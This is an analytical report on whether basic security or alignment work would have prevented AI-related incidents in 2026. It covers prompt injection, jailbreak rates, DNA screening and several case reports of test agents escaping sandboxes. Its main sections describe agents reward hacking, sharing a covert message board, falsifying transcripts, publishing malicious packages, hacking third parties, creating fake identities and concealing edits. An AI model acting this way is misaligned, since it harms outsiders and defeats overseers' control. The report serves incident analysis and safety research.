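An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, security researchers who had examined its code with OpenAI and Google models told its maintainers about two critical flaws. The maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes were in place.

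Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Prompt patching seems to have worked, though the flaws may also have been harder to exploit on real websites than people feared. Before the fixes existed, site owners could only reduce their exposure, as the BBC did, or limit what an intruder could reach from the web server.

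Alignment had no bearing on the PHP case, and model-side safeguards could have helped or hurt. A strict filter on a commercial model might have slowed someone writing an exploit, but it might also have blocked the researchers who found the flaws. The flaws would then have stayed open until someone else, perhaps an attacker, found them.

More episodes like this are likely. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws in quick succession.

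### Why developers can do little about open-weight models

Safeguards fail on an open-weight model for the same reasons they fail on a stolen one. The user can leave out the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer has no account to ban. If the espionage group had used an open-weight model, Anthropic would not have known about the campaign or been able to end it.

Alignment work doesn't help either. Retraining can undo it, and a model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to break into a ministry.

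People also can't recall a tool after publishing it. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of abuse, but it kept spreading. The Hacker News cites a later count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the takedown. Researchers run some of the panels, so the number of attackers is lower.

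Safeguards still help. The illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions sell access to models that developers still run, so a developer can find and ban the accounts they use. The best closed models are also more than half a year ahead of open ones at hacking, so good safeguards keep each new level of ability away from most attackers for about that long.

### Hijacked agents

An attacker may not need their own model if the victim has one. In an attack called prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the victim's AI agent reads. If the agent follows the instructions, it uses the victim's access on the attacker's behalf.

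Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any text from strangers as one stream of words. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, but a model has to judge which is which. The NCSC argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate the problem as they can some older kinds of attack. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

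Success rates depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic published detailed figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In a restricted coding environment, none of the test attacks worked, even after 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. If every attempt had been an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach that level:

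1 − 0.822^8 ≈ 79%.

So even a very persistent attacker fails in some scenarios, while attacks succeed quickly in others. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and these particular rates have probably fallen.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions counts as alignment work under the definitions used here, because it aims to keep the agent doing what its user intends. This makes hijacking the one kind of outsider attack in which alignment research directly protects the victim. Least privilege also protects the victim, without depending on the model's judgement. An agent that can read a mailbox but can't send anything can't forward the mailbox to a thief, however many times the thief tries.

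Both remedies were missing in a case at Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. The company used a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports, which anyone on the internet could submit. In *Clinejection* (February 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan warned that an attacker could plant text in a report to take over the agent, and from there reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Cline fixed the agent's setup but left a working credential in place. Eight days after the warning, somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version, which people downloaded about 4,000 times before the company withdrew it roughly eight hours later. The added code only installed another AI agent, but it could as easily have been ransomware.

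A model that reliably ignored planted text would have prevented this. So would a sorting agent with no route to the publishing credentials, and that fix was available immediately, without any research. But agents with less access are generally less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues measured this loss in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by surrounding a model with conventional software that tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden uses of it. The protected agent completed 77% of a set of office tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. That is a small loss for a bank, but companies selling agents compete on what the agents can do, and users who meet too many restrictions tend to switch the restrictions off.

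### Biological misuse

Biological attacks are the strongest argument against relying on cybersecurity alone. Patching software doesn't stop someone from making a dangerous virus with an AI model's help, and the potential harm is much larger than in any of the cases above.

An invented example shows how much depends on this one risk. Suppose the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that kills 100 people is 5%, and the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic that kills a million is 0.1%. The expected deaths are 5 and 1,000. If the basics prevent 90% of the first risk and none of the second, they prevent

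4.5 / 1,005 ≈ 0.4%

of the total. If the chance of the pandemic is instead one in ten million, its expected deaths fall to 0.1, and the basics prevent 88% of the total. Nobody knows the true probability well enough to choose between these answers.

The evidence on how much models help is mixed. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) posed difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. But answering questions is not the same as doing laboratory work. In a trial published in February 2026, the research organisation Active Site had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The participants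 used models from mid-2025, which are far behind today's, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The trial is reassuring about novices using those models, but much less so about a trained biologist using a model from late 2026.

Developers' main barrier to misuse is **model-side safeguards**, which have improved a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic had trained to block dangerous scientific help. They cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful questions, in every system it had tested. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven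 hours between two models released six months apart. Seven hours will discourage a casual user, and the developer may notice the attempts and ban the account. A determined group can spend much longer, or use an open-weight model, though that model may be weaker.

Alignment work adds little, for the same reason as in hacking: the danger is the user's purpose.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone with a design for a virus still has to make the virus, and the easiest way is often to order pieces of DNA from a company that manufactures them. Many of these companies check each order against databases of dangerous sequences and verify that the customer is a legitimate researcher. This screening is especially useful because it works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any.

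Suppose that half of would-be attackers use commercial models, whose safeguards stop 90% of them, and the other half use open-weight models, which stop nobody. Safeguards alone then stop 45%. If screening independently catches 80% of those who remain, the share that gets through both is

0.55 × 0.2 = 11%,

and the two controls together stop 89%. In reality the attackers who get past the safeguards are probably also better at getting past screening, so the true figure would be lower.

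Screening has not been nearly that good. In a 2023 test approved by the FBI, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order. Some suppliers don't screen at all, and laboratories can buy desktop machines to make DNA themselves.

AI can also help people design sequences that the databases don't recognise. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to design tens of thousands of altered versions of toxins and other harmful proteins, without physically making any. Existing screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers privately, and after an update the tools caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to remain dangerous.

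Most governments have left screening voluntary or tied it to research funding. A US framework from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the administration missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed rules in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty for suppliers, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in early 2026 would do much the same. This is slow progress for a control that so many experts recommend. The obstacles are mostly political and commercial, and suppliers that screen carefully have higher costs than competitors that don't.

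Screening DNA orders counts as security rather than alignment because it restricts access to something dangerous, checks who is asking, and works without changing any model's aims. Basic screening needs no new research, although keeping up with AI-designed sequences does. But people don't usually count screening among the security basics. A company could spend its whole security budget on patching, multi-factor login and network separation without causing a single extra DNA order to be checked. Biology therefore supports the general claim that mundane controls can prevent catastrophes, but undermines the narrower claim that the money should go to cybersecurity.

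## Case report: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In the attacks described so far, people chose the targets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside researchers have all published accounts of it.

The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its handling of the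 incident or how training had produced the behaviour, so the evidence on those matters comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Because the transcripts were so long, they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

### The test and the two models

OpenAI was running ExploitGym with its safety classifiers off to find the upper limit of its models' hacking ability and decide what safeguards they needed. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, without direct internet access or permission to communicate with the others. But the sandboxes shared a package server, from which agents could install software, and that server was connected to the internet.

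About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% or so ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of similar size.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because not every software flaw can be turned into a working attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Agents were instructed to use only the vulnerability they were given and warned that any other approach would fail.

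### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began in training, before the July test. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that, by mistake, depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break into the package server to get online, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and agents that were supposed to be isolated came to use the server as a message board.

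By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the server. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a zero-day to gain administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the alarm to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents kept going until their traffic crashed the server on 4 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" these warning signs. The alarm had worked, so the failure was in basic incident response.

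OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known route to administrator control and rebuilt the system. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

### The escape

The repair held for less than two days. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website through it just after midnight on 8 July. They also set up a new message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

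On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got out anyway by exploiting another flaw in the package server, which OpenAI had exempted from its block on outgoing traffic. This is some of the best evidence in the case about ordinary isolation, because the block itself worked against a very capable model.

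The agents' motive was **reward hacking**. Each task required them to retrieve a hidden value, and within hours agents on the board had worked out how to calculate these values from public information. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to check how they had obtained each answer. They hoped to find information about the grader, or records of other models' attempts, on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records.

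OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method. The agents could have gotten full marks by submitting the values they already had, so the break-in could not improve their score.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Per task, an unsolved one was about

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47 times

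as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents had also taken over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, and they used it as a base for the attack. The exposed credentials and the open application were basic security failures by third parties, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could easily have prevented them.

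The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process uploaded datasets. They read secrets from one of its servers and then ran commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised server process to administrative control in several groups of machines. Weak internal separation made this possible, because credentials found on one machine gave access to many others. The agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

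The harm to customers was small by comparison. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later timeline, which lists five customer datasets whose contents the agents accessed. All five were apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

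Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered that social engineering. But about 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and at most six that considered it.

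Luck may have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Discovery and response

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. Detection was difficult because most of the agents' attempts failed, and the successful route was "hidden inside the noise", according to the company, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the original response was slower than it should have been.

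Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring detected a separate attack by agents on the company's own research systems, partly through a recently published Linux flaw that was still unpatched on one machine. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, 13 days after the agents regained internet access.

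OpenAI stopped the tests, removed the package server from its sandboxes and locked away the research model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

Investigators at Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

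OpenAI's classifiers also interfered with the outside investigators' analysis until the company gave them access without the classifiers. The investigators call this access crucial to their work.

This is a real drawback of model-side safeguards, and it did not affect the agents, whose classifiers were off. It's hard to say how large the drawback is, since Hugging Face does not report how much time it lost. Hugging Face also had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself, but a hospital under attack might have neither.

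Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and the facts support that. OpenAI found that its production classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, so filters that hindered the defenders could also have hindered the attack. A better remedy is to give defenders access to less restricted models. They need to arrange this in advance, because a provider can't easily verify a stranger who asks for help with attack code during an emergency. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready on one's own machines, which makes open-weight models useful to defenders even though their misuse is so hard to control.

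### The but-for test

The table applies the test to each failure separately.

| Failure | Kind | Would removing it have stopped the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Package server with internet access, shared by the sandboxes | Basic: separation, least privilege | Probably |
| Zero-days in the package server | Not basic | No, if OpenAI had fixed only one |
| Alarm on 27 June that did not stop the test | Basic: logging and response | Probably |
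| Production monitoring not applied to tests | Beyond basic: a model reads the agents' reasoning | Probably, if staff had acted on it |
| Credentials and an application left exposed by third parties | Basic | Possibly |
| Unknown flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing | Not basic | Possibly |
| Weak separation inside Hugging Face | Basic | No, but the damage would have been much smaller |
| Reward hacking by the models | Alignment | Yes |
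| Impossible tasks in the benchmark | Test design | Probably |

OpenAI fixed one zero-day in early July but left the server connected to the internet, and the agents soon found others. This was close to a real experiment in relying on patches. Faster patching would not have helped, but removing the server's route to the internet would have made those flaws much less useful. This basic measure has a drawback, because agents need software packages for many legitimate tasks, though a fixed local copy of the packages would have been enough for some of those tasks.

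The effect of removing the 14 exposed credentials is harder to judge. It might only have delayed the agents, because agents had already found six others in May. On the other hand, they tried to open new Hugging Face accounts, and OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans. They also tried to falsify their transcripts to fool the grader, and Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small, obvious tests, and the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. It is less clear that anyone would have acted on the alert, because staff had investigated a correct alarm on 27 June and let the test continue.

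Alignment passes the test most clearly. Agents that reported that the task was impossible and stopped would have had no reason to look for Hugging Face. Alignment was also the only remedy that would have protected Hugging Face no matter how badly OpenAI and the third parties had secured their systems.

But alignment has to be extremely reliable when a company runs so many agents. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting an attack, and that better instructions reduce this to 0.01%. The expected number of attackers falls from 200 to 2. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one attacks is still

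1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Two agents would probably do much less damage than 700 working together. But making each agent behave a hundred times better would not by itself have made the test safe to run in a leaky sandbox.

The security and alignment failures were also connected. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. In training, agents sometimes got around broken tasks by hacking into parts of their environment, and were rewarded for it. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site had no way to set, so it took control of the machine, changed the time and scored well. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Better isolation in May might therefore have produced a better-behaved model in July, so a simple but-for test understates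 the value of security basics.

### The dispute over the cause

Many security engineers see the incident as a classic isolation failure. Jason Keirstead, for example, complains that the agents did not need access to the caching proxy, which was part of the package server. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, goes further, arguing that no agent went "rogue", because a system built for ExploitGym is supposed to break into servers, and that the real issue was "OpenAI's sloppiness".

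There is strong evidence that OpenAI was sloppy. It knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the package server, and two days later it restarted the tests with a rebuilt version of the same server. But the August investigation contradicts the claim that the agents were only doing their job. Their instructions allowed them to exploit one particular vulnerability in one target, and many of them wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. Weak security would not excuse a human tester who broke into another company after being given such instructions.

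In July, OpenAI handled and announced the event as a security incident. By late August, it was describing four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. According to CyberScoop's summary of the technical report, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its developers did not intend.

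This reading fits the transcripts well. However, OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which does not fit its own timeline. The July attack was unusually large, but agents had been leaving each other notes and attacking the same server since May, in different tasks and in training as well as testing.

Critics writing in Tech Policy Press object to the terms "isolation failure" and "misalignment" because either can hide management's decisions. The first makes the event sound like an engineering mistake, and the second makes it sound like the model's fault. But people at OpenAI decided to let the run continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July. They also launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, without the monitoring they already used on much of their other work. Measuring a model's full hacking ability was a reason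 to switch off the classifiers, which block such work, but not to leave out monitors that only read what the agents write.

Legal responsibility is still unsettled. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet. Gravestein (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve its evidence.

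The critics' point is compatible with the other two explanations, and it matters for spending. OpenAI already employed security engineers and alignment researchers, and some of its staff had seen the warning signs. Hiring more of either would have achieved little if nobody with the authority to stop a test had understood what was happening. OpenAI has since told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied to the 27 June alarm, responders would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in, without any advance in security or alignment research.

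## Case reports: test incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for similar incidents, and it found three within a day. Over the next two months, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also acknowledged that their models had acted against outsiders during tests. These cases are useful for the comparison because the testers made different mistakes from OpenAI's. AISI had even given the models internet access on purpose.

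### Four incidents at Anthropic

All of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve hidden data, the flag. The testing company Irregular built the exercises. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed. It was also not told which systems were off limits. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions.

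The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. It accidentally cut off its target machine by giving it a network address that clashed with another one. This made the task impossible, so it tried to quit, but another misconfiguration made the quit command fail. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other routes, reached the internet, and got into a third party's machine. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, and read one person's private information before its token budget ran out.

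Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target before it found the real company. It then downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part.

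The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise contained instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the target to install it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. Registering with PyPI required an email address. Getting one seemed to require a phone number, which cost money, so the model looked for cryptocurrency. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

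Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One company's scanner leaked its own credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

The fourth model, an unreleased research model, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques, including reading credentials from an exposed debug page. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

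Anthropic first took that as a hopeful sign. But when its researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would stop within a hundred actions with probability

1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 43%.

The chances may not be independent, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model could have continued indefinitely.

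The victims' defences were poor. In the first three cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude exploited only basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and interfaces without a login. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Anthropic's two verdicts

Anthropic changed its explanation over the following six weeks. On 30 July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was offline and had arguably reasonable grounds to think the targets were simulated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. One was biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the internet was real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the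 sake of a narrow task. In September Anthropic added that it had been too confident in inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

The evidence of biased reasoning is fairly strong for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions during the incident.

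Recognising that the target might be real did not reliably stop Mythos 5, either. The researchers replayed the moment when it was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept it from publishing the package by the original route.

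Other replays suggest that the test's designers could have prevented much of this with a few sentences. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A firm note from the operator stopped Opus 4.7 completely. When the research model was offered a working way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it always took it within four turns of losing its target. Clear instructions and a way to quit are neither computer security nor alignment research, and they take very little effort to add. But because the reminder's effect faded within a few turns, relying on such measures would be risky in runs that last a day or more.

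Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. It admits that it had largely relied on that one layer of defence. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision first;
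- confirm that someone could actually solve the challenge;
- write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment;
- run a live monitor that can end the test.

Anthropic found that the model-side classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

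### The search for more cases

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January incident, which turned up in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

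That is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but not conclusive. A Claude model did the second stage, and the transcript monitor's failure shows that a model can wrongly accept another model's excuses. But the search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, which is the one case known to have misled the monitor.

METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial term was eight weeks from September, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on the report, so the review can't settle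 what caused the incidents.

### Meta, Google and a second case at OpenAI

Meta and Google have confirmed similar events. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Beyond confirmation that a model got into a real company, the but-for test requires knowing how the model reached the internet, what its instructions were and how well the victim had protected itself.

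OpenAI had a second, smaller case. Hexnode, a software company, reports that on 4 August OpenAI disclosed a misconfigured test in which one of its models exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The accident with Opus 4.7 was almost the same. Checking whether anyone already uses an invented company's name takes a few minutes and would probably have prevented both accidents.

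### The UK institute's test

The UK incident is harder to blame on a configuration mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

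In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created fake identities to press for its approval. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files containing malicious code and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

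The institute found no resulting harm. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and shut down every run within an hour. The institute says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

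This incident involved concealment, which Anthropic did not find in its own four incidents. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged both the model's overreach and its dishonesty severe. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later replayed the scenario to find out how far the agent believed the people were real, but this is still unclear.

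This is the nearest that any known incident comes to one that correct configuration alone would not have prevented. The connection was open because the institute wanted it open, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. Even so, several basic limits were missing:

- Fine-grained network controls, which restrict what an agent can reach or do online. The institute already used them in all its other evaluations.
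- Monitoring of the runs as they happened. The alert came from general security monitoring, after the fact.
- A written rule against acting on the open internet or deceiving people.
- A check that the task was solvable as described. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that the only solution lay outside the intended scope.

Network controls would probably have been the most effective of these, but they are harder to design than a simple block. Many hacking tools are on GitHub, where the agent also attacked the project, so the institute would have needed to let agents download from the site while stopping them from opening accounts or posting. The missing solution explains only part of the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

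The incident also allows a rough comparison of models under similar conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. The rates should have been closer if the open connection were the only cause. Part of the gap may reflect ability, since a weaker model might fail to create a convincing fake identity. The nine runs were also not independent, because some agents built on what others had left behind. Still, the comparison is some of the best evidence from real incidents that the choice of model matters when security is equally loose.

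### Counting the incidents

The table shows the results of the but-for test for each known incident of 2026 in which a model under test acted against outsiders. "Correct configuration" means the test environment was set up as its operators intended. The last column shows whether basic security measures by the victim would have stopped the intrusion.

| Incident | Correct configuration | A model that respected its limits | Victim's basics |
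|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 and PyPI | Yes | Yes | Probably, for the database |
| Anthropic: research model | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Probably | Yes | No, but far less damage |
| OpenAI: real website | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| UK institute: mainly Mythos 5 | No | Yes | Yes, code review did stop it |
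| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Excluding those at Meta and Google, there were seven incidents. Correct configuration would have stopped six of them, basic security measures by the victim would have stopped five, and a model that stayed within its limits would have prevented all seven. If the UK institute's missing network controls count as a configuration error, correct configuration would also have stopped all seven.

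In the table, a model that never overstepped would have prevented every incident. This is close to true by definition, because the table lists incidents in which a model overstepped. Some of those entries are also generous. Anthropic's prompts set no explicit limits, and the research model thought the machines it was attacking belonged to the exercise. To stop, it would have needed better judgement about where it was as well as respect for the rules.

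Anyone can close a connection and check that it is closed, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a model that always respects its limits. But a security fix helps less if people keep forgetting to apply it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and the UK institute all had gaps in their tests in the same year, even though they all employ people who understand sandboxes.

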